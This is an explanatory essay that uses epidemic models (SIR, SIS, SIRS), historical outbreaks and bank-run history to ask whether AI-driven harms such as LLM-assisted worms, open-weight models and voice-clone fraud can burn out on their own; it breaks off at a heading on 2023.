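# Why AI-driven harms may not burn out on their own

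## What it means for a harm to burn out

In epidemiology, burnout is the end of an outbreak that has used up what it feeds on, without anyone stopping it. A new virus reaches a town, infects most of the people it can infect, and dies out because those who remain are too few to keep it going. AI-driven harms are harms that people do with artificial intelligence systems, or that the systems do while running without close supervision. The label covers a computer worm that uses a language model to break into its next machine, and it also covers a cloned voice on the telephone asking a grandmother for bail money. Whether harms like these can burn out is an open question. The argument that they cannot runs like this:

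1. Epidemics and financial panics end by themselves.
2. They end because they exhaust something they feed on.
3. AI-driven harms do not exhaust what they feed on.
4. Society cannot supply lasting immunity instead.
5. So AI-driven harms continue until someone stops them, and go on if nobody does.

The parts of this argument can fail separately. Premises 1 and 2 mostly supply a contrast. If premise 1 is false for panics, because a central bank can stop one by lending freely instead of waiting for it to end, AI-driven harms would look less unusual but would last just as long. The conclusion depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Both are broad claims about AI-driven harms in general, so they have to hold for harms as different as worms and telephone fraud. The conclusion also leaves open how bad the harms remain. A harm that never ends can still be rare, just as an endemic infection is continually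 present in a population at a level that may be high or low.

### The SIR model

Testing premise 3 requires a definition of exhaustion. Epidemiologists have had a good one since Kermack and McKendrick published their theory of epidemics in 1927. The simple version in use today is the SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) model. A susceptible is a person who can still be infected, or a machine in the case of a computer worm. According to *Stochastic epidemic models*, a survey of the field by Britton (2009), the model assumes that people who recover are completely immune from then on, that nobody is born, dies, arrives or leaves during the epidemic, and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which modellers call a well-mixed population.

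Write s, i and r for the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered, so that s + i + r = 1. They change over time as follows:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Here β is the number of people per unit of time whom one infected person meets closely enough to infect. Only a share s of those meetings involve someone susceptible, so new infections appear at the rate βsi. Infected people recover at the rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average.

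The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone is susceptible. It equals β/γ, the number of contacts per week times the number of weeks a person stays infectious. As people become immune, the number falls in proportion to the susceptible share, s, so the current reproduction number is R = R0 × s. The middle equation then becomes di/dt = γi(R0s − 1), so infections grow while R is above 1 and shrink once it is below.

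An infection that lasts a week and has R0 = 2.5 grows from one case to 2.5, then about 6, then about 16, and at first nothing slows it down. But each infection permanently leaves one fewer person who can catch it. By the time 20% of people have caught it, R has fallen to 2. At 60%, R is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. This is the herd immunity threshold, the immune share of a population above which each case causes fewer than one new case. The general formula is 1 − 1/R0. It applies however people became immune, and Britton gets the same expression for a perfect vaccine that people receive before the infection arrives.

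An epidemic that reaches the threshold does not stop there, though. At that moment the number of infected people is at its peak, and each of them goes on to infect almost one other person. To find out where the epidemic does stop, divide the first equation by the third. This gives ds/dr = −R0s, and hence s = e^(−R0r) if nearly everyone starts out susceptible. At the end nobody is infected any more. So if z is the share of the population that caught the infection at some point, then r = z and s = 1 − z, and

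1 − z = e^(−R0z)

This is the final-size equation. On the left is the share of people who escaped, and on the right is the chance of escaping all the infectious contact that the others produced. For R0 = 2.5 the solution is z ≈ 0.89, so about 89% of the population gets infected in the end. Other values of R0 work out like this:

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infected by the end | Infected beyond the threshold | R after the wave |
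|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 89% | 29% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 23% | 0.08 |

Epidemiologists call the infections beyond the threshold the overshoot. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues prove in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) that the overshoot in this model cannot exceed 29.84% of the population, a maximum it reaches when R0 is about 2.15. When R0 is much higher, almost everyone has been infected before the peak, so few people are left to infect after it. In a rough check against the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, they found an overshoot of 30%, compared with the model's prediction of 29%.

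The example also shows that "exhaust" is a slightly misleading word for premise 2. When the epidemic with R0 = 2.5 ends, 11% of the population has never had the infection and could still catch it. The infection dies out because susceptible people become too rare for each case to replace itself. An AI-driven harm could likewise burn out while many potential victims remain. That depends on whether having fewer of them makes the next case harder to bring about.

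### The same infection without immunity

Now suppose that recovery leaves no immunity, so that a person who gets over the infection can catch it again at once. *Recent Advances in Epidemic Modeling* (2021) sets out this SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) next to the SIR model, and R0 has the same formula in both. Since there are only two groups, one equation is enough:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

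The infected share stops changing when the right side is zero, which happens at i = 0 or at i = 1 − 1/R0. For R0 = 2.5 the second value is 60%, and the infection settles there. This equals the herd immunity threshold because in both models R equals 1 when 40% of people are susceptible. In the SIR model, about 37% of the population has recovered by that point and 23% is ill, and the illness then declines. In the SIS model, the whole 60% is ill, and that share stays constant. With an infection that lasts a week, the average person would catch it about 31 times a year.

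R0 alone does not determine whether an outbreak will end. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* reports that at R0 = 1.5, the number of infected hosts tends to zero under the SIR model but stays above zero under the SIS model, which also produces more infections in total.

The 60% lasts forever only in the equations. In a finite population, there is always some chance that everyone infected will recover before infecting anyone else. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* (2021) points out that this must happen eventually, whatever the value of R0. But when R0 is above 1, the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, so the infection might die out soon enough to matter in a village, but a large city can't count on it.

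Much real immunity wears off over time, which modellers represent with the SIRS model. If people recover at a rate γ and lose immunity at a rate ρ, the share of the population infected in the steady state is (1 − 1/R0) × ρ/(ρ + γ). If the infection lasts a week and immunity lasts a year, on average, and R0 is still 2.5, about 1.1% of the population is infected at any one time, compared with 60% under the SIS model. But new people are infected each week as others recover, so the number of infections over a year equals about 59% of the population.

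This bears on premise 4. Immunity that fades can greatly reduce a harm without ending it, so it may be true both that people are learning to spot the harm and that it isn't going away.

### Failing to take off, burning out, fading out

An infection can disappear from a population without burning out. In *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, Peel, Pulliam and colleagues (2014) simulated infections in wild mammals and defined three ways an infection can disappear. An infection failed to take off if it caused fewer than five cases in total. Epidemic burnout following the first wave meant that the infection took off but died out within two years of its introduction. Endemic fade-out meant that it lasted at least two seasons and then disappeared. The exact cut-offs are a matter of convenience, but the three events have different causes.

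An outbreak can fail to take off by chance. Even with R0 well above 1, the first infected person may recover before infecting anyone else. Under the usual assumption about how long people stay infectious, the chance that an outbreak starting from one case fizzles is 1/R0, or 40% when R0 is 2.5. Britton checked this by simulating 10,000 epidemics with R0 = 1.5 in a community of 1,000 people. The predicted share that fizzle is 66.7%, and 67.8% did. In almost all the others, the total number of cases was within about 100 of the predicted 583, so hardly any outbreaks fell between a fizzle and a major epidemic.

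An outbreak that fizzles leaves almost all potential hosts susceptible, so it is poor evidence about the next attempt. If an infection with R0 = 2.5 arrives five separate times, and each arrival has a 0.4 chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.4 to the fifth power, about 1%. Repeated arrivals of a virus depend partly on accidents of travel, but a person can simply release a computer worm again.

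Burnout comes later, in the trough after a large first wave, when there are few cases and few susceptible individuals remain. *WKB theory of epidemic fade-out in stochastic populations* (2009) calls this same event "epidemic fade-out" and stresses that it happens on the fast timescale of the epidemic itself. Endemic fade-out can happen at any time after this trough, once the infection has settled at some level and chance fluctuations bring the number of cases to zero.

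How often that happens depends heavily on the size of the population. The statistician Maurice Bartlett proposed in the 1950s that measles was more likely to fade out in towns below a "critical community size", and *Epidemic Extinction in a Continuous SIRS Model with Vaccination* (2026) likewise finds that infections persist better in bigger cities. But the critical size isn't fixed. Peel and colleagues defined it as the population in which an infection has a 50% chance of lasting ten years, and it varied more than a hundredfold when they changed only how tightly the animals' births were clustered within the year.

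### How likely burnout is

An infection with R0 = 2.5 has an R of 0.27 by the end of its first wave. At that rate, a million week-long cases dwindle to one in about 19 weeks. Births add new susceptibles, but if people live for 70 years on average, the susceptible share takes about 28 years to climb from 11% back to the 40% at which the infection could grow again, long after the cases would have run out at that rate.

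In *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model*, Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024) added births and deaths to the SIR model and derived an approximate formula for the probability that a new pathogen goes extinct after a major epidemic. The formula agreed closely with simulations that track every individual. Burnout is almost certain for typical acute immunizing infections (short illnesses that leave a person immune) in well-mixed human populations of realistic size. A longer infectious period always makes burnout less likely. Persistence is least likely at an intermediate R0, which is about 2.57 for the shortest infectious periods, very close to the value in the worked example here, and falls to about 2 for longer ones.

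This supports premise 2 but is a problem for premise 1. According to the model, using up susceptibles can end an epidemic unaided, and almost always should. Yet many common infections persist. Parsons and colleagues conclude that births alone do not add enough susceptibles to explain this, so something missing from the simple model must sustain these infections.

One candidate is fading immunity. *The probability that an emerging infectious disease will burn out* (2024), a conference poster from the same project, extends the formula to the SIRS model and finds that shorter immunity always lowers the chance of burnout. By that calculation, SARS-CoV-2 was almost certain to persist once it had taken off.

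Another possible reason infections persist is that real populations are patchy. As Peel and colleagues recount, measles tends to fade out in small communities but survives across a network of them because travellers carry it back in. *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction* (2026) simulates a more extreme case, in which a region where recovery brings immunity borders on a region where it does not. The first region has only one wave, but if that wave reaches the border, it can start activity in the second region that continues long after the first region's wave has ended. This happens more often when the regions are larger. Whether an infection burns out therefore depends on the population it is spreading in, and the same infection can burn out in one population and persist permanently in a neighbouring one.

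Premise 1 therefore needs a "some" in front of it even before anyone mentions AI.

### Four conditions for burnout

Everything that kept an infection alive in these models did so by breaking one of the assumptions of the SIR model. Put the assumptions back and they amount to four conditions:

1. The stock of susceptibles is finite.
2. It refills slowly compared with the speed of the outbreak.
3. Immunity lasts.
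4. The agent disappears with its last host.

The first condition is obvious, since an outbreak cannot run short of something unlimited. The second is a matter of degree. Human births refill the stock, but 28 years is slow compared with 19 weeks. Infections last longer where hosts turn over faster, as in *High turnover drives prolonged persistence of influenza in managed pig herds*. Faster human births also help infections persist. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* reports that a birth rate of 40 or more per thousand people a year could halve the critical community size for measles. The third condition separates the SIR model from the SIS model, and the SIRS example shows how wide the range between them is.

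The fourth condition is easy to miss because it holds automatically for most viruses. In the SIR model, the epidemic is over the first time nobody is infected, since a new case can only come from an existing one. This can fail if the agent can persist without spreading, or if new cases keep arriving from outside. *Modeling the Potential Impact of Host Population Survival* looks at tuberculosis, which can lie dormant in a person for years, and notes that a pathogen survives the trough only if it lasts until the number of susceptible people has built up again. *An epidemic in a dynamic population with importation of infectives* (2015) models arrivals from outside by assuming that a fixed fraction of newcomers to a population are already infectious. As long as that fraction is above zero, the infection can always return after dying out.

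These conditions are a guide with exceptions. An infection can fail one of them slightly and still burn out, as happens in the model with births, and an SIS infection in a hamlet may die out by luck within weeks. For an AI-driven harm to persist, it therefore has to break a condition by enough, and fast enough, to get through the trough.

### Three kinds of AI-driven harm

AI-driven harms differ in where the next case comes from, and for that reason they appear to break different conditions.

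A self-replicating harm comes from an agent that makes and spreads its own copies, such as a computer worm. This kind of harm most resembles a disease. Each infected machine infects others, R has its ordinary meaning, the number of vulnerable machines is finite, and a software patch works as a vaccine. AI might change the third condition. An ordinary worm that relies on one flaw can't infect a machine whose owner has fixed that flaw. If a worm could use a language model to find a different flaw, the patched machine would be susceptible again, and the outbreak would move from something like the SIR model towards something like the SIS model. The second condition may also weaken, because new machines and software appear much faster than new people do. Both possibilities depend on how well such a worm works in practice.

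A persistent harm is one whose tool stays available after its maker withdraws it or a court bans it. The clearest candidates are AI models with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the model's numerical parameters and anyone can copy and run them. Such models put the fourth condition in doubt. A virus disappears when it has no hosts, and even tuberculosis bacteria need a living person to hide in, but a file can sit unused on a disk for ten years and then work as well as it did on the first day. A file that nobody runs does no damage, though, so the survival of the tool does not by itself mean that the harm continues. Someone must still want to use it and find it worth the trouble compared with newer tools.

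A redeployed harm recurs because people keep launching it, since each attempt costs little and makes money. Fraud with cloned voices would be an example. The victim of a fraudulent call does not pass the fraud on to the neighbours, so R, taken literally, is zero. An epidemic with an R of zero would end. But the next call comes from the fraudster, who is outside the population of victims, much like the infectious newcomers in the importation model, so the fourth condition fails. The first condition also looks doubtful, at least in practice. If a campaign deceives one person in 10,000, the other 9,999 can still be targeted by the next campaign, so the number of susceptible people has barely fallen.

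The epidemic comparison is weakest for redeployed harms, and in one respect the difference makes things worse. Herd immunity protects people who are not immune because the immune people around them break the chains of infection. Fraud that goes straight from the fraudster to each victim doesn't spread through such chains. If 60% of a town learns to hang up on scam calls, only those people benefit directly, and the calls work as well as before on everyone else.

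The skeptical 60% can make fraud less profitable, and a fraudster who loses money on each attempt has a reason to stop. How well this deters fraud depends on the break-even blocking rate, the share of attempts that must fail before an attack costs more than it earns. As each attempt gets cheaper, that rate gets closer to 100%.

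## How real epidemics ended

Cases fall whenever R is below 1, and running out of susceptibles is only one way to get there. Isolating the sick, closing schools and staying at home also lower R, because they reduce the contact through which people infect each other. The SIR formula can include this with one more factor:

R = R0 × s × c

Here s is still the susceptible share, and c is the share of ordinary transmission that still takes place, which is 1 in normal life. For an infection with R0 = 2.5, R falls to 1 when 60% of people are immune, or when nobody is immune but people prevent 60% of transmission (c = 0.4). The two situations look much the same on a chart of cases at first. They differ later because s stays low for as long as immunity lasts, while c returns to 1 as soon as people go back to normal life.

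An epidemic can therefore end in four ways. It can burn out by running out of susceptible people. Public health measures can hold c down until the last case is gone. People can also lower c by becoming more careful on their own. Or the infection can become endemic, with R averaging 1 over the years. Under Premises 1 and 2, burnout is the normal ending.

### SARS stopped with almost everyone still susceptible

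Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) probably began in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The epidemic was over by 11 July 2003, when the worldwide count stood at 8,437 infections and 813 deaths (Chowell, Castillo-Chavez and colleagues, 2004, *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS*).

Most people in Hong Kong were still susceptible to SARS when the epidemic ended, so it can't have ended because the virus ran out of people to infect. In *SARS-CoV Antibody Prevalence in All Hong Kong Patient Contacts*, Leung, Chung and colleagues (2004) tested 1,068 close contacts of the city's 1,755 confirmed patients. None of these contacts had been diagnosed with SARS, and only two (0.19%) had antibodies. They had far more exposure than the average resident, so Leung and colleagues treat 0.19% as an upper limit for the general population. They cite an R0 of 2.7, which puts the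 herd immunity threshold at 63%. Most eligible contacts never gave blood, and some may have refused because they suspected they had had SARS. But even if the true figure was ten times higher, 98% of the city was still susceptible. *Anti–SARS-CoV Immunoglobulin G in Healthcare Workers, Guangzhou, China* also suggests that the general population there lacked immunity.

Bell (2004), in *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*, reviewed the control measures for the World Health Organization and gave most of the credit to finding and isolating patients, quarantining their contacts and controlling infection in hospitals. SARS happened to suit this approach because patients were not very infectious when their symptoms began and became most infectious in the second week. Nobody observed transmission before symptoms. In Hong Kong, the average time from first symptoms to hospital admission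 fell from 9.3 days in late February to one day by mid-May, so patients were in hospital well before their most infectious days. This lowered c while s stayed close to 1.

The same approach worked in places with different outbreaks. *SARS Transmission and Hospital Containment* (Gopalakrishna, Choo and colleagues, 2004) called early detection and complete follow-up of contacts the critical factor in Singapore. Beijing had the largest outbreak, with 2,521 probable cases and more than 100 hospital admissions a day at its height (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*, 2004). Governments often introduced many measures at once, so Bell could not say how much masks or school closures contributed. But thermal scanners at borders detected no cases among more than 35 million arriving travellers.

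Stopping an epidemic this way leaves the population unprotected. In 2004, someone caught SARS in a laboratory and set off another, smaller outbreak, which health workers had to stop in the same way. The virus had stopped circulating in the population but still existed, so the fourth condition for burnout didn't hold either.

### Influenza came in waves and then stayed

*Projecting the SARS-CoV-2 transition from pandemicity to endemicity* (Cohen, Spiro and Viboud, 2022) describes a different pattern for influenza. The pandemics of 1918 and 2009 both began with several closely spaced waves in the first year. Pandemic influenza viruses have historically gone on to circulate for 10 to 50 years. By the usual rough estimate, the 1918 virus infected about a third of the world's population.

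Cohen and colleagues list several reasons the early waves receded: the seasons, the closing and reopening of schools and, in 1918, restrictions on mass gatherings. A fall in cases was therefore poor evidence that the virus was running out of people to infect. The change to ordinary seasonal influenza was slow. In Denmark, the ages of those who died took about seven years after 1918 to return to the usual pattern.

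Doctors misread a decline in the Russian flu in 1890. The pandemic had begun in Central Asia in 1889, and its cause is uncertain but may have been a coronavirus. Physicians expected it to die out in late spring 1890, according to *What we can learn from the dynamics of the 1889 'Russian flu'* (Brüssow, 2021). England and Wales had 4,523 influenza deaths that year, then 16,686 in 1891 and 15,737 in 1892, and the number stayed high until 1894. More than nine in ten of the deaths from 1890 to 1894 came after 1890.

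The same records contain a better candidate for burnout. England and Wales had hardly any influenza deaths for four decades after an epidemic in 1847–48, and Brüssow asks whether the virus had stopped circulating there. We can't be sure, because doctors then had no test for influenza and diagnosed it by symptoms.

### COVID-19 and the second wave in Manaus

COVID-19 was much harder to stop by isolating patients. Cohen and colleagues estimate that around 50% of its transmission happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any. If R0 is 2.5, isolating every patient at the first symptom would still leave R at about 1.25, and cases would keep growing.

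Broader restrictions could stop a wave early. Wuhan had its outbreak under control in March 2020. *Seroprevalence and asymptomatic carrier status of SARS-CoV-2 in Wuhan City* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found antibodies in only 1.68% of the healthy people tested there that spring. In the Italian town of Vo', the figure was 3.5% in May 2020, and *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics and transmission from community-wide serological testing* reports that contact tracing had done little to suppress the epidemic. Nearly everyone in both places could still catch the virus. China, Australia and New Zealand controlled it well at first but later had resurgences, which Cohen and colleagues attribute partly to travellers and partly to new variants such as Omicron.

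Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, came much closer to a test of whether an epidemic burns out on its own. Most of the city's population caught the virus in the first wave, in the spring of 2020, in which Nguyen and colleagues found a large overshoot. If recovery had brought lasting immunity, Manaus should have been safe from another large wave for decades. Six months later it had a second wave, with a new strain, that killed more people than the first.

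*Severity of SARS-CoV-2 reinfections in second wave determines likelihood of mild endemicity* compares two explanations for the deaths in the second wave. One is that immunity had waned and the new strain was different enough to get past what remained, in which case the endemic disease would be severe. The other is that people who had recovered could catch and spread the virus again but were still protected against severe illness. The deaths would then have been mainly among people who had escaped the first wave, and later infections could be fairly mild.

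Antibody surveys may also have overstated the first wave, in which case more people were still susceptible than anyone thought. That might explain part of what happened, but people did catch the virus twice. *Reinfection with SARS-CoV-2 and Waning Humoral Immunity* (Goldman, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient infected twice in 2020, 144 days apart, and sequencing showed two distinct strains. One patient with severe emphysema is little evidence of how common reinfection was at the time. Since then, most people have had COVID-19 more than once, as *Oscillation in the SIRS model* (2025) notes.

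### How the susceptible pool refills

People can lose immunity because their antibodies decline, or because the virus mutates until their antibodies no longer recognise it well. Both processes make people susceptible again, so a model can combine them. *The role of antibody-mediated immunity in shaping the seasonality of respiratory viruses* (2025) gives each person an antibody level that rises after infection and then decays at a single rate, which represents both processes. In this model, epidemics can return at regular intervals even without seasonal changes.

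Fading immunity makes burnout much harder. After the first wave of the infection with R0 = 2.5, births alone took about 28 years to refill the pool of susceptible people enough for cases to grow again. If immunity lasts a year on average, its loss refills the pool that much in about 20 weeks. R climbs throughout those weeks, so cases fall more and more slowly. A million cases would shrink to about a thousand and then start to increase.

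*The probability that an emerging infectious disease will burn out* finds that SARS-CoV-2, once it had taken off, was almost certain to persist beyond its first wave. On this view, the time to eliminate it was at the very beginning, when cases were few and each chain of infection might still have died out by chance.

Estimates of how quickly immunity fades differ widely. Marenduzzo, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillation in the SIRS model*, infer from the Omicron waves that immunity lasts about ten weeks. In their model, each epidemic leaves a few isolated infections, which start the next one once enough people have lost their immunity. But Bullen, Heriot and Jamrozik (2023), in *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation*, suggest a typical gap of one to two years between infections, based on related coronaviruses. With ten weeks of immunity, a week-long infection and R0 = 2.5,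 the average person would catch the virus nearly three times a year, compared with about once every 20 months if immunity lasted a year. The ten-week figure therefore looks too short, unless a great many reinfections go unnoticed. At either rate, immunity would fade fast enough to keep the virus going in a large population.

The simple SIRS model may be too optimistic, because in it each person loses all their immunity at once. *Extending SIRS epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* (2022) compares this with immunity that fades gradually, keeping R0 and the total amount of immunity the same. Gradual fading leads to more infection in the endemic state and means that a population needs more vaccine to reach and maintain herd immunity.

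### Why caution produces plateaus and repeated waves

People avoid each other when cases are high and relax when cases fall. Suppose again that R0 is 2.5 and nobody is immune. Cases stop growing once they are high enough to make people cut their contacts by 60%. If cases drop below that level, people relax and R goes back above 1, and if cases rise above it, people become more careful and R falls below 1. Cases therefore plateau at a level that depends on how much risk people will tolerate. But people are reacting to infections that happened a week or two ago, so they tend to become careful and relax too late, which can turn the plateau into a series of waves.

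Getz, Salter and Vissat (2022), in *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics*, added this kind of caution to an SIR-type model. They assumed a well-mixed population of identical people whose contact rate falls as the infected share rises. This makes the curve much flatter and gives it several peaks, instead of the single peak that a constant contact rate produces. They built the model mainly for teaching, so it's better evidence that caution can produce waves than that it produced any particular wave.

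Waves can also stall when nobody is reacting to the news. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues model this in *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics leads to waves*. People who socialise a lot tend to catch an infection first. Once many of them are immune, the infection has to spread among people with fewer contacts, and the wave stops early. But the model assumes that each person's social activity drifts back to their own average over about 30 days. Some people who stayed in during the first wave are therefore going out a month later, and infections rise again or level off.

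To test this, they fitted the model to COVID-19 deaths in the American Midwest up to mid-November 2020 and projected the rest of the winter. The projection was close, while the ordinary SIR model put the peak almost three times too high and about a month too late. Phone data showed that people's movements changed only modestly over those months, so a new burst of caution doesn't obviously explain the winter peak. Caution probably mattered more in the spring of 2020, when movement changed sharply.

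This model could also explain why so many infections persist when the SIR model predicts they should burn out, a question Parsons and colleagues left open. If the first wave stalls early, it never overshoots the herd immunity threshold by much, so no deep trough follows in which the infection could die out.

Caution and restrictions both leave people who avoid infection susceptible, but that is not a reason to reject them. In *Waning Immunity and the Second Wave*, a model calibrated to the United States, the disease becomes endemic even under the best distancing policy. But that policy lowers the peak and delays the waves, which reduces the strain on hospitals and allows more time to develop treatments.

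### How much of the premises survives

Premise 1 describes waves fairly well but infections poorly. Waves of influenza and COVID-19 receded repeatedly, often with some help, but the viruses stayed. SARS disappeared because people stopped it. Some infections do burn out naturally, and measles in small, isolated communities is probably the clearest case, but few infections fit the SIR model that closely. Premise 2 has the same weakness, because exhaustion helps end waves but seldom eliminates the infection.

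Epidemics may seem to end on their own more often than they do because people stop calling them epidemics. The WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over on 5 May 2023. That September, *Endemic means change as SARS-CoV-2 evolves* (2023) described COVID-19 as a disease whose level still depended on new variants, behaviour and public policy.

Endemic circulation can still be a large improvement on an epidemic. Bullen and colleagues argue that immunity makes later infections milder on average even when it cannot prevent them, although a second wave can kill more people than the first, as happened in 1891 and in Manaus. An AI-driven harm that never went away would be like many diseases in that respect, but it would be worse than most of them if the hundredth encounter with it did as much damage as the first.

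## Why financial panics stop

Fear spreads through a bank's depositors a little like a disease, with those who haven't yet withdrawn as the susceptible people. In the SIR model, each infection makes the next one slightly harder because fewer susceptible people remain, but each withdrawal in a bank run gives the remaining depositors a stronger reason to withdraw because it leaves less money for them. A run that nobody interrupts therefore speeds up until the bank has nothing left to pay out.

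### A bank run in numbers

Banks let people withdraw their deposits at any time but lend the money out for years. If too many depositors want their money at once, the bank has to call in or sell its loans early, often at a loss. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this mismatch can bring down a bank whose loans are good. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates the model with a bank that has 100 depositors.

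In this example, 100 depositors each put $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in projects that return $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank pulls out after one year. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after one year, though nobody knows yet which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two. People who need money early would have got only $1 by investing on their own, so the bank gives them a kind of insurance.

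If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank pays out $32. The other $68 grows to $136, which is enough to pay the remaining 75 depositors $1.81 each, so none of them has a reason to withdraw early.

Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw after one year. The bank can raise only $100 by then, so it pays 78 people and has nothing for the last 22. A depositor who doesn't need the money yet should still join the queue, because anyone who waits will get nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by acting differently, given what the others are doing.

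Withdrawing early pays $1.28 for as long as the bank has money. What a depositor gets by waiting depends on how many others withdraw:

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

A depositor should run if they expect withdrawals to exceed the tipping point of 56.25%, and otherwise wait. Since 25% is far below that, a few nervous customers are not enough to start a run. Diamond argues that a run requires a signal that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles could start one even if many readers know the story is false, because they may expect others to act on it.

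With a guarantee, depositors no longer have to guess whether others will withdraw. Suppose the government promises $1.81 to everyone who waits, whatever happens to the bank. Waiting is now better than withdrawing in every row of the table, so the 75 patient depositors wait. The bank then has enough to pay everyone, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a private insurer would need large reserves to make such a promise believable, while a government can rely on its power to tax. But if depositors doubt the promise, they run anyway, and the government has to pay.

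The bank could also stop the run by announcing that it will pay the first 25 people and then close until the second year. In this example that works just as well, since the bank keeps enough to pay $1.81 to everyone who waits. A real bank doesn't know exactly how many customers will need cash, so suspending withdrawals can leave people unable to pay wages or bills.

### Short of cash or insolvent

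The bank in this example is illiquid, meaning its investments are worth more than it owes, but only if it can hold them. An insolvent bank owes more than its investments are worth even if everyone waits. Suppose the projects return only $1 per dollar invested, however long the bank holds them. After the usual 25 withdrawals, the remaining $68 is still $68 a year later, and the 75 people who waited get 91 cents each. Withdrawing early is now the better choice whatever the others do. A guarantee would still stop the run, but taxpayers would have to cover the $68 shortfall.

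Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, built this distinction into his advice to the Bank of England in *Lombard Street* (1873). In a panic, he argued, the Bank should lend as much as anyone with good security asks for, because refusing even one sound borrower would spread alarm through the market within half an hour. It should turn away borrowers with bad security. It should also charge a very high rate of interest, as a "heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", so that people who did not really need the money would leave it for those who did.

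Bagehot based this on the Bank's record. In the panic of 1825, it first tried to protect its reserve by lending as little as possible, and credit nearly disappeared. The panic ended after the Bank reversed course and lent in ways it never had before. In 1866, the Bank entered the panic with about £5.8 million in reserve and lent £13 million in a few days. This emptied the reserve, and the government had to help. Bagehot still thought lending was the right policy, because a Bank that refused to lend would have lost its deposits anyway.

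He also complained that nobody knew in advance what the Bank would do, which made panics more likely and more frightening. The economist Humphrey describes the ideal case, in which the central bank's commitment to lend calms people so well that the bank never has to make the loans. Something close to this happened in 1847, when the government gave the Bank permission to break the legal limit on its use of reserves and the Bank got through the panic without doing so.

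### 1907: three weeks of runs

In October 1907, the speculators F. Augustus Heinze and Charles W. Morse lost a fortune trying to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors then ran on the banks connected with the two men (Moen and Tallman, *The Panic of 1907*). Those banks belonged to the New York Clearing House, an association through which the city's banks settled payments with one another. Four days after the scheme collapsed, the Clearing House announced that it had examined the banks and found them solvent. It also forced out their managers and offered loans, and the depositors calmed down.

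The run had meanwhile spread to the trust companies. They took deposits much as banks did, but kept only about 5% in cash, compared with 25% at national banks, and most of them were not members of the Clearing House. Knickerbocker Trust asked the Clearing House for a loan on 21 October, but the Clearing House refused. The financier J.P. Morgan sent someone to inspect Knickerbocker's books, but there was too little time to tell whether the company was solvent, so Morgan refused as well. Knickerbocker closed the next day after paying out nearly $8 million, which set off runs on other trusts.

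Knickerbocker is a strong counterexample to Bagehot's claim that turning away unsound borrowers would not make a panic worse. Liberty Street Economics' *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016) compares its closure to the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Knickerbocker may not even have been unsound, since it reopened in March 1908 with $2.4 million of new capital. Illiquidity and insolvency are easy to tell apart in an example with 100 depositors, but a banker with one evening to read the books may not be able to do it.

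Morgan soon changed his mind. He and the Clearing House banks lent to the Trust Company of America, but its depositors kept withdrawing for two more weeks. On 26 October the Clearing House began issuing loan certificates, which its members could use to settle debts with each other and so save their cash for depositors. The same day, the banks limited how much cash customers could take out. Moen and Tallman also credit large imports of gold with the recovery of the New York market, so it is hard to say which measure helped most.

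The runs on the Heinze banks ended within days, while the runs on the trusts lasted about three weeks. Diamond's account of runs may explain the difference. To stop a run, someone has to convince every depositor that it will stop and that the other depositors believe this too. The Clearing House could do this for its own members by announcing that they were solvent. The trust companies had only emergency loans from people who had just let one trust close.

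### 2008: a guarantee that paid nothing

Money market funds buy short-term debt and try to keep each share worth $1, so investors treat them much like bank accounts. Before 2008 they had no deposit insurance. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of debt from Lehman Brothers, which declared bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents.

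A loss of three cents was enough to start a run on money market funds, including safer ones. McNamara (2016) reports that within a week, investors took roughly $300 billion out of prime funds, which lend to companies as well as governments. On Friday 19 September, three days after the Reserve Primary Fund's announcement, the US Treasury said it would guarantee the money that investors already had in participating funds. The guarantee did not cover money added later, because officials worried that covering it would lead people to move their savings out of ordinary banks.

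The programme eventually covered more than $3.2 trillion, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*. The Treasury backed it with only $50 billion, about 1.6% of that sum. It had projected losses of $2.5 billion, but paid out nothing and collected $1.2 billion in fees. Funds could not sign up until 29 September, so for the first ten days investors had only the announcement.

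This looks very much like the guarantee in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but the Federal Reserve also intervened on the same Friday. It announced loans that let banks buy assets from the funds, so that the funds could pay investors who still wanted to leave. The New Bagehot Project notes that scholars disagree about how much each programme contributed. It also counts $439 billion of withdrawals between 10 September and 1 October, some of which may have come after the guarantee. The rescue as a whole seems to have stopped the run, and it seems the guarantee did not need to pay anyone to succeed.

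### 2023: a weekend after the bank had failed

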